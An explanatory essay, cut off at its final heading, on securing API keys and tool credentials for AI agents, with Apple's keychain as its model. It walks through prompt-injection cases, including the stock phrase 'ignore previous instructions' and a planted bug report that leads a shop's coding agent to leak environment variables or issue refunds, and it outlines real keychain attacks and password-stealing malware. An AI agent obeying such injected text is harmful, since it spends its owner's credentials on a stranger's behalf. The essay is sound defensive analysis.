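# Apple's keychain as a model for how AI agents hold API keys and tool credentials

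## Why agents need credentials, and what can go wrong with them

Apple's keychain is an encrypted store on a Mac for passwords, cryptographic keys and other secrets. One password unlocks the whole store, and each secret has its own list of the programs that may use it. A program that needs a secret requests it from the keychain, so the owner doesn't have to type it each time or leave it in a file.

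AI agents now need the same kinds of secrets. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, together with the programs it starts. It may edit code, publish software, send email or move money, and the services it uses require proof that each request is allowed. Whether the keychain is a good model for holding these credentials depends on how agents use them and what can go wrong.

### How an agent calls a service

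A language model by itself only produces text, and tools turn that text into action. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, distinguishes retrieval tools, which collect information (a web search, reading a file), from execution tools, which change something (writing a file, sending an email, running a command). The agent runtime sits between the model and its tools. It is the ordinary software that launches the model, runs its tool calls and owns its network connections.

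An agent works in a loop, which *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes for coding agents. The model reads its context, the transcript of everything so far, and proposes a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and the exact arguments. The runtime executes the call and adds the result to the context, which the model reads before proposing the next call.

An agent might call a tool to open a pull request (a proposed code change) on GitHub, a site where developers keep code. The tool is often a thin wrapper around the service's API, the interface through which programs send it requests. GitHub treats the agent like any other client program, as South (2025) points out in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation. The agent therefore needs a credential to prove that it may make the request, which can be a password, an API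 key, a token or a private key. Usually the client adds a line to the request that begins with the word "Authorization" and ends with the token, and the service checks the token before it acts.

Many agents reach services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. In MCP, the wrapper is a separate program called an MCP server, which needs a credential for the service behind it. MCP's original design had no authentication. South notes that developers added it later, but that in late 2025 authentication between the MCP server and the service still often relied on custom code.

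### Where the credential sits

Agents mostly inherit credentials that are already on the machine. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) lists those typically found on a developer's machine: an SSH key for logging in to other computers, a GitHub token, a profile for a cloud provider, and a token for publishing packages. The developer put them there for her own use, but the agent can use them too because it runs under her account.

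API keys are often kept in environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Programs pass their environment variables on to the programs they start, so a key meant for one tool also reaches every script the agent runs. In *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) count this among the operating-system weaknesses that agents speed up but did not create.

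Configuration files can also expose credentials. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) found that most MCP servers take their credentials from command-line arguments or environment variables, and that these often come from a configuration file kept by the application that hosts the agent. Its examples were the official servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab. Astrix's *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (2025) found that about 88% of the servers it surveyed needed credentials and 53% relied on static keys or tokens, which people rarely replace. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard by which a service issues limited, short-lived tokens with the owner's approval, and 79% of API keys were passed through environment variables. Ganesan cites a survey of public GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, 2,117 of which still worked.

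A credential can also sit in the prompt, because a user pasted it into the conversation or a developer wrote it into the agent's instructions. This is the hardest case to clean up. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) traces a pasted key into conversation history, execution logs, the agent's long-term memory, code the model writes, and error messages. Most of those systems are designed to store information and retrieve it later. Code is especially likely to leak a key. GitGuardian, which scans public code for secrets, reports that changes co-written with the coding agent Claude Code leak secrets at about twice the general rate, though it also blames human habits.

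The fourth place is the operating system's own secret store, which on Apple systems is the keychain. The four places are not fully separate. Agent "skills", for instance, are add-on packages that combine written instructions with scripts. The instructions enter the model's context, while the scripts inherit the machine's credentials. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) reports that the combination can expose a secret that neither part would reveal alone.

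### Bearer credentials and scope

Most of these secrets are bearer credentials, which work for anyone who holds a copy, from any machine. A payments key copied from a laptop works equally well from a rented server in another country. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use in every way that any other holder can. The service requires no proof beyond the token itself.

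A credential's scope is the set of actions and resources it permits at the service. A GitHub token might allow its holder to read one repository (one project's store of code) and nothing else. If a program tries to change the code with that token, the service rejects the request, and the standard defines an error code for this, "insufficient_scope". Each service defines its own scopes, with no central registry, so a developer can narrow a credential only as far as the service allows.

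Custody is where a credential is kept and who can read it. Scope, which is what the credential permits, is a separate matter, so a securely stored key may still permit far too much.

### Text that acts as an instruction

Agents have to read text written by strangers. Prompt injection is text that an agent reads as data but that steers it like an instruction. David C gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and one candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. If the model follows the hidden line, the candidate has directed the recruiter's software without having access to it.

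Older kinds of injection attack can be prevented because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation, since it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C therefore thinks nobody is likely to ever fully prevent injection attacks on language models. Training and filters lower the success rate, but Bouras and colleagues cite a study in which attacks on widely used coding editors succeeded up to 84% of the time.

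The rest of this discussion uses one example. A developer who runs a small online shop asks a coding agent on her laptop to fix a checkout bug. The agent has access to three credentials. Her GitHub token can read and write all her repositories, her payments API key can look up orders and issue refunds, and her email token can send messages from the shop's address. The agent must read the bug report to learn what is wrong, but a stranger wrote the report on a public page and may have added instructions for the agent below the bug description.

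### The confused deputy

If the agent obeys that paragraph, it becomes what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that is led to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. The name comes from a story in Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company had given it permission to write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and entered it as the destination for his debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

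The customer had no right to access the billing file, but the compiler did, and it could not specify whether a given write should use the customer's authority or the company's. Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds them inadequate. The compiler could check for the billing file's name and refuse to write to it, but someone would have to update the compiler whenever another sensitive file appeared. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but soon had applications that needed more than two. Hardy's solution is the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for his output file, but he could not give it one for the billing file because he would not have one.

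Agents are in much the same position. According to Hegelich and colleagues, an agent takes instructions from both the person who installed it and whatever outside document or tool description it retrieved last. In the shop example, the agent uses the developer's credentials for every request it makes, including requests prompted by text a stranger wrote.

But the agent is in a worse position than the compiler. Hardy's compiler received its two file names separately, one typed by the customer and one built into the program, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. The model receives the developer's request and the bug report as one stream of text. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit what a fooled model can do. One rule he favours would reduce a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing.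 Applied strictly in the shop, that rule would stop the agent from saving its own fix, because the stranger who wrote the bug report has no right to change the code.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight rules for designing protection into computers. Writers on agent security often return to two of them as ways to limit damage.

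Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. Fixing the checkout requires access to one repository, but not permission to issue refunds or email customers. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) applies this rule to agents and recommends basing permissions on the task, so that an agent sent to fix a failing test does not also gain write access to the pipeline that builds and releases the software.

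Some experimental evidence supports this. Bouras and colleagues built a system that sets an agent's permissions from the user's request and the names of the project's files, before the agent reads any file a stranger could have altered. It then gives each sub-agent only its share of those permissions. They planted malicious instructions in repair tasks and ran each setup 75 times. The harmful action succeeded in 3 runs with their system, compared with 33 to 47 runs with each of three looser setups. The agents finished about as many repairs either way. The test covered only five small Python tasks, and the researchers acknowledge that an injected instruction can still make an agent misuse any permission it needs.

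Complete mediation means that the system must check every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder conclude that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should distrust any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed. Identifying the source is the harder requirement for agents, because a request the developer wanted and one a stranger planted come from the same program, under the same user account.

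### Three kinds of harm

In the shop, the stranger's paragraph might ask the agent to post its environment variables as a comment, supposedly to help with diagnosis. If the agent does so, the stranger has a copy of the payments key and can use it from his own machine until someone cancels it, even after the agent has stopped running. Thieves can also take keys straight from the disk. A 2025 attack through the Nx software packages did this, and by Ganesan's account it collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines.

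The paragraph might instead ask the agent to refund a particular order, to "reproduce the fault". The agent would then misuse the key without anyone copying it. Kenney and colleagues stress that an agent that holds no secret can still carry out a destructive operation if something else supplies the credential. A model that misunderstands its task can also issue the same refund without an attacker. Storing the key more securely doesn't prevent this harm. Limiting what the key can do would help, as would an independent check on the action itself.

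It can also be hard to tell who used a credential. If the payments company's log shows a refund made with the shop's key, the refund could have come from the developer, the agent, a script the agent ran, or a thief with a copy of the key. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) states that when an agent acts with a person's credential, no later log can be used to tell its actions from that person's. The theft of a key may also leave no trace. Saltzer and Schroeder compare a good record of intrusions to a strong padlock on a flimsy cabinet, where the thief must at least damage the cabinet to get in. They observe that computers seldom provide such evidence, because a break-in usually does no physical damage.

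The third harm does not always occur. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) describes how some coding agents commit code under their own names, which at least separates the agent from the developer in the project's history. The paper also cautions that a recorded human approval shows that someone with authority approved a change, but not what that person understood.

### The five parts of the keychain design

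Five features of the keychain bear on these harms, and each can be tried on agents separately.

1. The single unlock. One password makes every secret in the store readable. Saltzer and Schroeder describe the same arrangement with a vault of diamonds, where anyone with the combination can take any of the stones. In the shop, one password would open the GitHub token, the payments key and the email token together.
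2. The per-item list. Each secret has an access control list (ACL), which names the programs that may use it and what they may do with it. The payments key could list the shop's accounting program and leave out the agent.
3. The prompt. When a program that is not on the list asks for a secret, the Mac asks the person at the keyboard whether to allow it.
4. The lock. The store can close again, and programs then get nothing from it until the next unlock.
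5. The handing over of the secret. Once a request has passed the checks, the program receives the secret itself and presents it to the service.

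## Apple's original Mac keychain

Apple first built the keychain for PowerTalk, a mail system released in 1993 that collected messages from several services, each with its own password. The keychain kept those passwords in one encrypted file that the user opened with a single password. The Eclectic Light Company's *A brief history of keychains* (2025) dates it to about September 1993, probably in System 7.1.1. Users could get the keychain only by installing all of PowerTalk and the software around it, which few did, and Apple soon abandoned the project. Apple brought the keychain back without PowerTalk around 1999, probably in Mac OS 8.6 according to the Eclectic Light Company, although Apple told developers in 2000 that it had first shipped with Mac OS 9. From 2001, Mac OS X created a keychain for every user account.

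The Mac now has two keychains, which Apple describes in *TN3137*, a technical note for developers. The file-based keychain dates back to the 1990s, and the data protection keychain came from the iPhone. Access control lists are a feature of the file-based keychain. Apple describes that keychain as "on the road to deprecation" but has not officially deprecated it, and programs that use Apple's current programming interface still get it by default. It is also easier for command-line tools to use, including many coding agents, because the data protection keychain only works with programs in an app-like package that carries a special profile.

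### What an item contains

Each entry in the keychain is called a keychain item. In *Security*, a talk at Apple's developer conference, keychain engineer McLeod (2001) divided items into passwords, cryptographic keys and certificates. Passwords could be for a file server, an internet service such as email, or anything else. McLeod encouraged developers to store cookies and software serial numbers in the keychain too, and Apple's *Keychain services* also lists credit card details and short notes. An API key is a short string of text, so a program can store it as a password.

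An item consists of the secret itself, called the data, and attributes that describe it (the server, the account name, a label, the date of creation) so that a program can find it later. Apple's *Keychain items* describes the attributes as publicly visible. Kiehtreiber (2013), in *Protecting Secrets with the Keychain*, another talk to Apple's developers, explained that every program a user runs on a Mac can see all of that user's items. The access list only controls which programs may retrieve the data. He therefore advised developers to put anything a user might consider secret, even a Social Security number, in the data.

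In the shop example, a script run by the coding agent could thus find out, without asking anyone, that the developer has a payments key, a GitHub token and an email token, and which account names they are stored under. It would not have the secrets themselves, but could use these details to request specific ones.

### From the typed password to the stored secret

Apple publishes the code for this keychain. *BLOBFORMAT*, a note included with the code, describes most of the cryptography step by step, and *dbcrypto.cpp* implements it.

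When the user types a password, the software feeds it and a salt of 20 random bytes into PBKDF2, a standard function for turning a password into a key. The keychain file stores the salt but not the password. Here, PBKDF2 repeats a hash calculation 1,000 times to slow down anyone who tries to guess the password. The result is a 24-byte master key for triple DES (3DES), an older encryption method.

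The master key decrypts one small record, which holds an encryption key and a signing key. Apple's software generated both at random when it created the keychain. The software uses the signing key to compute a check value over the record. If the result differs from the value in the file, the password was wrong.

The encryption key then unwraps the key for an individual item, and that item key decrypts the secret. A description of this last step on docs.rs, a documentation site for software written in the Rust language, comes from a developer who checked it against keychains that macOS had written. The whole chain is as follows:

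```
master key                  = PBKDF2-HMAC-SHA1(password, salt, 1000 rounds)
encryption and signing keys = 3DES-decrypt(master key, database record)
item key                    = 3DES-unwrap(encryption key, key record)
secret                      = 3DES-decrypt(item key, item data)
```

Some accounts of the Mac keychain give its encryption method as AES-256-GCM, but that belongs to the data protection keychain. The file-based keychain uses 3DES throughout, and an early version of the code, Apple's *dbcrypto*, already generated a random 3DES key for each keychain. McLeod explained the choice in 2001. Mac OS 9 had used a proprietary method with 128-bit keys, which Apple could not publish, so Mac OS X moved to a public one with 168-bit keys. (A 3DES key is 192 bits long, but one bit in every eight is only a check bit.)

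The extra layer of keys makes it easy to change the password. The software derives a new master key and uses it to re-encrypt the small record. The encryption and signing keys inside the record stay the same, so the items do not have to change. But anyone who copied those two keys before the password change can still decrypt the keychain afterward.

The same records also protect the access control lists (ACLs), because each record holds an item key and its ACL under one signature. If a program edited the file on disk to add itself to the payments key's ACL, the signature would no longer match, and the program could not produce a valid one without the signing key.

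On a running Mac, a background process called securityd enforces each item's access list. It holds the keys, and programs have to go through it. Apple's *securityd(1)* (2018) gives enforcing the access controls as one of two reasons for this arrangement. The encryption enforces the single unlock but not the lists, because one encryption key unwraps every item key, whichever program is asking. Anyone with the file and the password can therefore decrypt every item on another computer and ignore the lists.

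### Locking and unlocking

A keychain is either locked or unlocked, and McLeod defines it as unlocked when a key is available to decrypt its items. Apple's code closely matches this definition. Once the user has typed the password, the software keeps the master key in memory and discards the password. A function with the comment "Forget the secrets" releases the master key, the encryption key and the signing key. The software then needs the password again to decrypt anything.

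The default keychain has the same password as the user's account, so logging in unlocks it and logging out locks it, usually without the user noticing. When the user changes her login password, the Mac changes the keychain's to match. She can also lock the keychain by hand, and Apple's *SecKeychainSetSettings(_:_:)* describes settings that lock it when the Mac sleeps or after a period of inactivity. Kiehtreiber told his audience that the automatic locking settings were for paranoid people and that he used them himself.

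Apple's *SecKeychainLock(_:)* tells developers to lock the keychain only when the user asks, and otherwise to leave it unlocked so that the user doesn't have to unlock it again for another program. The advice makes sense because the lock covers the whole keychain. A program that locked it after reading one password would also shut out the mail program, the browser and any other program that uses it.

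So all three of the shop developer's credentials are normally available while she is logged in. She can't lock only the payments key while the agent works. But she could create a second keychain with a different password, keep the payments key there, and unlock it only when she needs to issue refunds. Apple's *Keychains* says that a Mac can have any number of keychains, but that the access controls are strong enough that most apps don't need a private one.

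The design also relies on somebody being at the keyboard. McLeod gave the example of a server in a locked closet, where a dialog would appear on a screen that nobody was looking at. A program can turn such dialogs off, but a request that needs one then fails with an error. The same thing happens to scheduled jobs and to programs started over a remote connection. Kiehtreiber guessed that this caused 50 to 80% of the problems people had with the keychain. His simplest remedy was to unlock the keychain first by supplying the password on the command line. For an agent running overnight, that would mean leaving the password, which opens every item, in a script or setting that the agent might be able to read.

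Apple's background services have a separate System keychain, which belongs to the machine instead of a user. Apple's *ssblob.h* defines an "auto-unlock record" for it, a file that contains the raw unlocking key. The Mac can therefore open the System keychain when nobody is present, but the keychain's security depends on who can read that file.

### The access control list

McLeod compared the keychain to a bank vault with a guard inside. While the door is shut, nobody can take anything. Once it is open, the guard checks the credentials of everyone who wants to remove a key. Each item has an access control list, which contains the guard's instructions for that item.

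Apple's *Access Control Lists* sets out the format. A list consists of entries, and each entry combines a set of operations with a set of trusted applications that may carry them out. One entry for a private key might let the mail program sign messages with it, for example. When a program asks to do something with an item, the system makes up to three decisions:

1. It looks for an entry that includes the requested operation. If there is none, it refuses, and the user sees no prompt.
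2. If there is such an entry, it checks whether the program is one of the trusted applications. If so, it grants access, also without a prompt.
3. If the program is not a trusted application, it asks the user, who can choose Deny, Allow or Always Allow. Always Allow adds the program to the entry, so the system will not ask about it again.

The program that creates an item is on the item's list of trusted applications by default. McLeod reasoned that this program supplied the secret, so the keychain might as well trust it with the secret later. In *Security*, a later conference talk, McLeod and Kiehtreiber (2002) said that a developer can also name other trusted applications when creating the item. The user can edit the list in Keychain Access, a utility that comes with the Mac, but the system asks her to confirm the change.

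She can also let any application use an item without a prompt while the keychain is unlocked. If she chose this for her payments key to stop the prompts, the key would be about as exposed during her working day as in an ordinary file. The encryption would still protect it if someone stole the laptop while it was switched off.

Apple made the lists permanent to reduce interruptions. On Mac OS 9, a dialog appeared each time a program used an item. The system had no secure way to store the user's answer, so users had to answer the same questions again after a restart. McLeod admitted that this "got really annoying". Mac OS X saves the answer in the item's list and keeps it after a restart. Users see fewer prompts, but a hasty approval stays in force until someone removes the program from the list.

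In *acl_keychain.cpp*, Apple's code behind the prompt, an item can require the user to type the keychain password instead of just clicking a button. The code can also be set to refuse programs with no valid signature without showing a prompt, and it refuses if the signature check fails for an unexpected reason. The dialog is displayed by a separate process, the Security Agent, rather than by the program requesting the secret.

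McLeod advised that these dialogs should follow directly from something the user has just done, such as clicking "connect". If a user sets up a mail account and the mail program asks for her keychain password 30 minutes later, she has no way to link the two events. An agent working through a long task will often prompt the user after a similar delay.

### How the keychain recognises a program

The list is useful only if the system can identify the program requesting access. Any program can use the name Mail, so in 2001 Mac OS X stored a hash of each approved program, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. When the program requested access again, the system recomputed the hash and compared the two. The weakness of a plain hash is that it changes with every update, so a new version of a trusted program looks like a different program.

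Code signatures solve this problem. The developer signs the program with a private key, and the system can check who signed it and whether anyone has altered it since. A new version signed with the same key keeps its identity. In 2013, Kiehtreiber told developers that the identities in the lists were code-signing identities, and that the keychain no longer worked very well for unsigned programs.

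Apple later added a second check. From version 10.11.4 of the Mac's operating system, items can also have a list of partition IDs, which are labels for broad groups of programs. Apple's *clientid.cpp* assigns them by looking at a program's signature:

| Partition ID | Which programs get it |
|---|---|
| `apple` | Apple's own programs |
| `apple-tool` | Apple's `security` command |
| `teamid` and a team identifier | Programs from the App Store or from developers with an Apple certificate |
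| `cdhash` and a hash | Programs with some other signature |
| `unsigned` | Programs with no signature |

A program has to pass both this check and the ordinary one, as Apple's *acls.cpp* shows. If the program's partition is missing when it tries to read a secret, the system can ask the user whether to add it.

The separate label for `security`, the command-line tool for working with keychains, is a sensible precaution because any script can run the tool. According to a comment in the code, the label stops the tool from automatically reading the items of Apple's other programs. Without it, a script could get those items by having a trusted Apple program fetch them, which is the confused deputy problem again.

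Partition IDs are coarse, however. All programs from one development team share an ID, and so do all unsigned programs. The ID also applies to a whole process, including any other code the process hosts.

### Two programs ask for the same password

Suppose the shop's developer reads customers' messages in Mail, Apple's email program, and her mail server uses an ordinary password. The first time Mail connects, it doesn't find the password in the keychain, so it prompts her for it. She types the password and ticks a box to remember it. Mail then creates an item with the server and account name as attributes and the password as data. The item's access list allows only Mail to decrypt the password, and its partition list contains `apple`.

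The next morning the developer logs in, which unlocks the keychain. Mail requests the item with that server and account name. The system finds an access control entry that covers decryption and lists Mail as a trusted application. It checks Mail's signature and confirms that its partition matches, then unwraps the item key, decrypts the password and copies it into Mail's memory. Mail connects to the server, and the developer sees no prompt.

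In the afternoon the coding agent installs a software package to help it test the checkout. A small program in the package, which she has never heard of, asks for the same mail password. It can find the item because the attributes are visible to every program she runs. The item has an entry for decryption, so the system does not refuse outright, but it shows a dialog because the program is not on the list.

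If she clicks Deny, the program gets an error. If she clicks Always Allow, the system adds the program to the list, and it can then read the password without a prompt, as Mail does. Allow covers only this one request, but that still gives the program a copy of the password, which will work from any machine until she changes it.

If the keychain had been locked, a request from either program would first have opened a dialog asking for the keychain password. By typing it, the developer would have unlocked every item in the keychain, not just the requested one.

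McLeod demonstrated part of this on stage. He removed Mail from the list of programs allowed to use its password and reopened it, and the system showed the same dialog it would show for any unlisted program. When he clicked Always Allow, the system added Mail back to the list. The system relies entirely on the list and does not assess whether a program is trustworthy.

This works well against the unknown program but gives much less protection against the agent. Suppose the developer clicked Always Allow when the agent needed her payments key for an earlier task. The stranger's bug report now contains an instruction to issue a refund, and the agent requests the key to carry it out. The system finds a valid signature and an approved program, so it releases the key without a prompt. It has identified the agent correctly, but it doesn't detect that the refund request came from the stranger.

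### Handing over passwords and keeping private keys

The keychain gives a program the password itself. In the sample code from McLeod's talk, the program sets aside memory and the keychain copies the password into it. After that, the keychain cannot control what happens to the copy.

Apple's advice about these copies changed. In 2001 McLeod considered it entirely appropriate for a program to keep a secret in memory after fetching it, since other programs could not read that memory. He only warned developers to stop the system from writing it to disk. During his demonstration, he expected Mail to prompt him for a password, but it apparently still had in memory the one he had typed while setting up the account, so he had to quit and start again.

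By 2013, Kiehtreiber was giving the opposite advice. A program should fetch a secret when it needs it, use it, and discard it. It should not keep the secret in memory, write it to a file, or pass it to a helper process for safekeeping. He reasoned that every copy puts the secret in one more place, and that a copy can't be retrieved once it has gone somewhere unexpected.

An agent runtime can follow this advice because it is ordinary software. It can fetch an API key, add it to a request, send the request and erase the key. But if a tool returns the key to the model as text, the model cannot erase it. The key stays in the context and can spread from there, like the pasted keys that Kenney and colleagues traced.

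The keychain handles private keys differently. The owner of a private key uses it to sign or decrypt data, and other people use the matching public key to check the signature. A program never has to send the private key anywhere, so the keychain doesn't have to give the program the key itself. McLeod said that a program could retrieve only a reference to a private key, never its data. The program passes the reference and the data to sign, and gets a signature back. Apple's other stated reason for routing requests through securityd is to keep private keys out of programs' memory. The ACL still applies, but it controls the key's use rather than its retrieval.

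Kiehtreiber argued that under this arrangement, "all is not lost" if an attacker takes over the program. The attacker can request signatures while controlling the program, but can't take the key and use it elsewhere. If an agent's credentials were kept this way, an attacker who took over the agent could misuse them but not steal them.

Most credentials that agents use don't get this protection. API keys and tokens are usually bearer credentials, which the keychain treats as passwords and hands over. The GitHub token is the easiest of the shop's three credentials to replace, because GitHub also lets developers upload code using a private key.

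Kiehtreiber had another suggestion, made about iPhone apps, for secrets that need weaker protection. Some apps work in the background while the phone is locked, so their secrets have to stay available then, and a thief might be able to reach them. A developer who also runs the service can have the app store a second secret, derived from the user's password, and log in with that. A thief who got the derived secret could attack that one service but would not learn the password, which the user may well have reused elsewhere. The same reasoning would favour giving an agent its own lesser credential instead of the owner's main one.

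The keychain can also help show which program retrieved a secret. According to McLeod, a program can ask to be notified whenever another program retrieves an item, and the notification identifies both the item and the process. He suggested using this to build a log. In the shop, such a log could show that the agent had read the payments key at 3:15, but not what the agent did with the key afterwards, because the refund request goes straight to the payments company.

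All of these choices rest on a premise that Kiehtreiber told developers to accept from the start: "These are the user's secrets." A developer can't use the keychain to hide anything from the user who owns it. The list protects the user from carelessly written or malicious programs, which is why engineers at Apple nicknamed the prompt the "rogue application alert". The user can always overrule the list, because the secrets are hers to give away. An agent does not fit neatly into this scheme. The keychain can restrict it like any other program running under her account, but she has also asked it to act for her, which requires some of the authority that the keychain reserves for her.

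## Attacks on the Mac keychain and Apple's second design

Security researchers have found several ways around the file-based keychain's access lists, and criminals have found it easier to ask the user for her password. These attacks worked without breaking the encryption because the design relied on false assumptions, such as that no other program could read securityd's memory.

Apple's data protection keychain would stop some of these attacks. It came from the iPhone and reached the Mac before the earliest attack described here, so Apple did not design it in response to them. But many agents can't easily use it.

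### Items created by the wrong program

The program that creates a keychain item also writes the item's access list. Xing, Bai and colleagues showed in *Unauthorized Cross-App Resource Access on MAC OS X and iOS* (2015) that a malicious program could abuse this by creating an item for another program to use. It gave the item the attributes the other program would search for and put both programs on the access list. When the other program went to save a password, it found the matching item, treated it as its own and stored the password there. The malicious program could then read the password, and the user saw no prompt because both programs were on the list.

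The design assumed that an item with the right server and account name must come from the right program. Apple's own sample code relied on this assumption, searching for an item and updating it if it found one.

Xing and colleagues found that a malicious program could also delete an existing item that it had no permission to read, then put its own copy in the same place. It could easily copy the item's attributes because every program could see them. The access list protected the secret inside an item but did not stop another program from replacing the item.

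The researchers tried this on OS X 10.10 and obtained the iCloud token that Apple's Internet Accounts stored and a Facebook password that Google Chrome had saved. Their test app ran in a sandbox, which restricts the files and devices an app can reach. Apple reviewed the app and approved it for the Mac App Store, and the researchers immediately withdrew it.

To find out how many apps were exposed, they collected 1,612 free apps from the Mac App Store, 198 of which used the keychain. An automatic scanner looked for any app that inspected an item's access list before storing a secret in it, and found none. The researchers then examined 20 of the 198 by hand and could attack 18. The other two deleted their old item and created a new one whenever they saved something, a practice that Apple discouraged. (The study's overall figure, that at least 88.6% of apps were vulnerable, also covers several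 other ways in which apps exchange data.)

Xing and colleagues reported the problem in October 2014, and Apple asked for six months to fix it. In OS X 10.10.3 and a test version of 10.10.4, Apple had changed the account name on iCloud items to a random nine-digit number, so that a malicious program could not guess it in advance. But the program could still read the number from an existing item and replace that item. Items for other services still used the owner's email address as the account name. The researchers did not test later versions.

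They also doubted that Apple could solve the problem alone, since the operating system cannot determine which app a set of attributes belongs to. An app could protect itself by checking the list before saving a secret, but Apple had never told developers to do this. As a stopgap, the researchers wrote a small program that watches the keychain files and warns the user when an unexpected program appears on an item's list.

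In the shop, the risk would come when the developer saved a new payments key. If a package her agent had installed earlier had prepared an item for that key, the Mac would save the key without showing her anything unusual.

### KeySteal

In February 2019 Linus Henze, an 18-year-old German researcher, demonstrated an app that could read passwords from the keychain without an administrator's password. At first he refused to give Apple the details because the company paid no rewards for reports of Mac flaws, according to MacRumors' *macOS Keychain Security Flaw Discovered by Researcher* (2019). He later changed his mind, and Apple released a fix on March 25.

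The access lists depend on securityd to correctly identify the program behind each request. The KeySteal attack left the lists unchanged but let a malicious app pass as one of Apple's own programs, which securityd allowed to read items without a prompt. Henze's conference slides, *Key Steal*, trace the flaw to a memory-handling mistake in an obscure securityd feature that did not work properly anyway.

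Apple (2019) fixed the memory error in the three versions of macOS it was then updating. Henze's slides show that Apple also tightened the identity check. The Mac reuses process numbers after a program exits, so securityd now also checks a second number that distinguishes the old process from the new one.

The fix did not change the arrangement that made the flaw so serious. Henze called the keychain a single point of failure and pointed out that securityd, the process in charge of it, does many unrelated jobs, any of which may contain a mistake. He found this flaw because the part of Apple's browser engine that handles web pages could contact securityd from inside its sandbox. According to MacDailyNews' *The tricky shenanigans behind a stealthy Apple Keychain attack* (2019), he thought the flaw might have been in macOS for five years or more. He still recommended the keychain, since the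 usual alternative is to reuse one password everywhere.

Unpatched Macs stayed at risk. CIRCL's *CVE-2019-8526* (2019), a public record of the flaw, shows that in April 2023, four years after the fix, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of those known to have been exploited.

### Keys in securityd's memory

Keeping an unlocked keychain's master key in securityd's memory is safe only if other programs can't read that memory. For several months they could, because of a flaw now known as CVE-2025-24204. Help Net Security's *macOS vulnerability allowed Keychain and iOS app decryption without a password* (2025) describes how Koh M. Nakagawa, a researcher at FFRI Security, found it. In macOS 15.0, Apple had mistakenly given a debugging tool called gcore an entitlement (a permission attached to a program's code signature) to read any process's memory. Nakagawa used gcore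 to find the master key in securityd's memory, which let him decrypt the login keychain without the user's password.

He discovered the flaw by accident. Microsoft had released a Mac tool for copying the memory of running programs, and he assumed it would be useless because macOS normally prevents this. When he tried it, it worked even on system processes.

Apple removed the entitlement. Help Net Security lists the fixed version as macOS 15.3, but Apple's description of the flaw, reproduced in Tenable's *CVE-2025-24204*, lists it as 15.4.

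Changing the login password after the attack would not shut out an attacker who also had the keychain file, because the underlying encryption key stays the same. If the keychain had been locked before the attack, there would have been no master key in memory to find.

Nakagawa expects more flaws of this kind. He noticed that another program had lost the same entitlement in an update, and took this as a sign that Apple did not review such permissions carefully enough. He also thought that companies gained little by looking for these mistakes themselves, since they could only wait for Apple to fix them.

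### Malware that asks for the password

By far the easiest way to get the keychain password is to ask for it in a fake dialog, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *How could someone steal your keychain's secrets?* (2023). That password is usually the login password too, and a thief who also copies the keychain file can decrypt it elsewhere without going through securityd.

A thief who can't trick the user can copy the keychain file and guess its password. The Mac's Secure Enclave, a separate processor that protects keys, can limit the number of guesses on the Mac, but not on a copy on another computer. File-based keychains are among the quicker password stores to crack this way, according to the Eclectic Light Company. Apple's encrypted iPhone backups face the same threat, but they repeat the hash calculation 10 million times for each guess, compared with 1,000 for the keychain, according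 to Apple's platform security guide (January 2026).

Most thieves prefer to ask the user for her password. In 2026 Microsoft described three campaigns in which web pages offered help with common Mac problems, such as a full disk, and told readers to paste a command into Terminal. The command installed malware that asked for the user's password, supposedly to install a helper program, and checked that the password was correct. In one campaign the malware then copied the keychain files. Apple limits wrong guesses at the login window but not after the user has logged in, because malware could otherwise lock the user out of her data by deliberately entering wrong passwords.

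One of these programs, MacSync, primarily targets the login keychain, according to ThaiCERT's *MacSync Stealer Malware on macOS Uses Fake Certificates and Chat App Impersonation*. Huntress' *Fake Claude Install Guide Leads to MacSync Stealer and RAT* traced one infection to a fake installation guide for Claude, Anthropic's AI model. People installing a coding agent are easy targets for this trick because the genuine instructions are also often a command to paste into Terminal.

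*Modular macOS Stealer Uses Kill Loops to Force Password Entry* (Mascellino, 2026) describes ClickLock, a program that keeps closing the user's programs, for up to 83 hours, until the user gives in. The security company Group-IB counted at least 100 victims in 33 countries over about two months. ClickLock displays a fake password dialog, but it also uses the same pressure to make the user approve the real keychain dialog and release the key that protects the passwords saved in Chrome. Apple has a separate process display the keychain dialog as a precaution, but that doesn't help here because the dialog is genuine and the user is the one who approves it.

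Apple has responded with two measures that try to keep the malware off the Mac but leave the keychain unchanged. It updated the Mac's built-in malware detection. Starting with macOS 26.4, the system also blocks suspicious text that a user tries to paste into Terminal and warns that it may be malware.

### How the data protection keychain works

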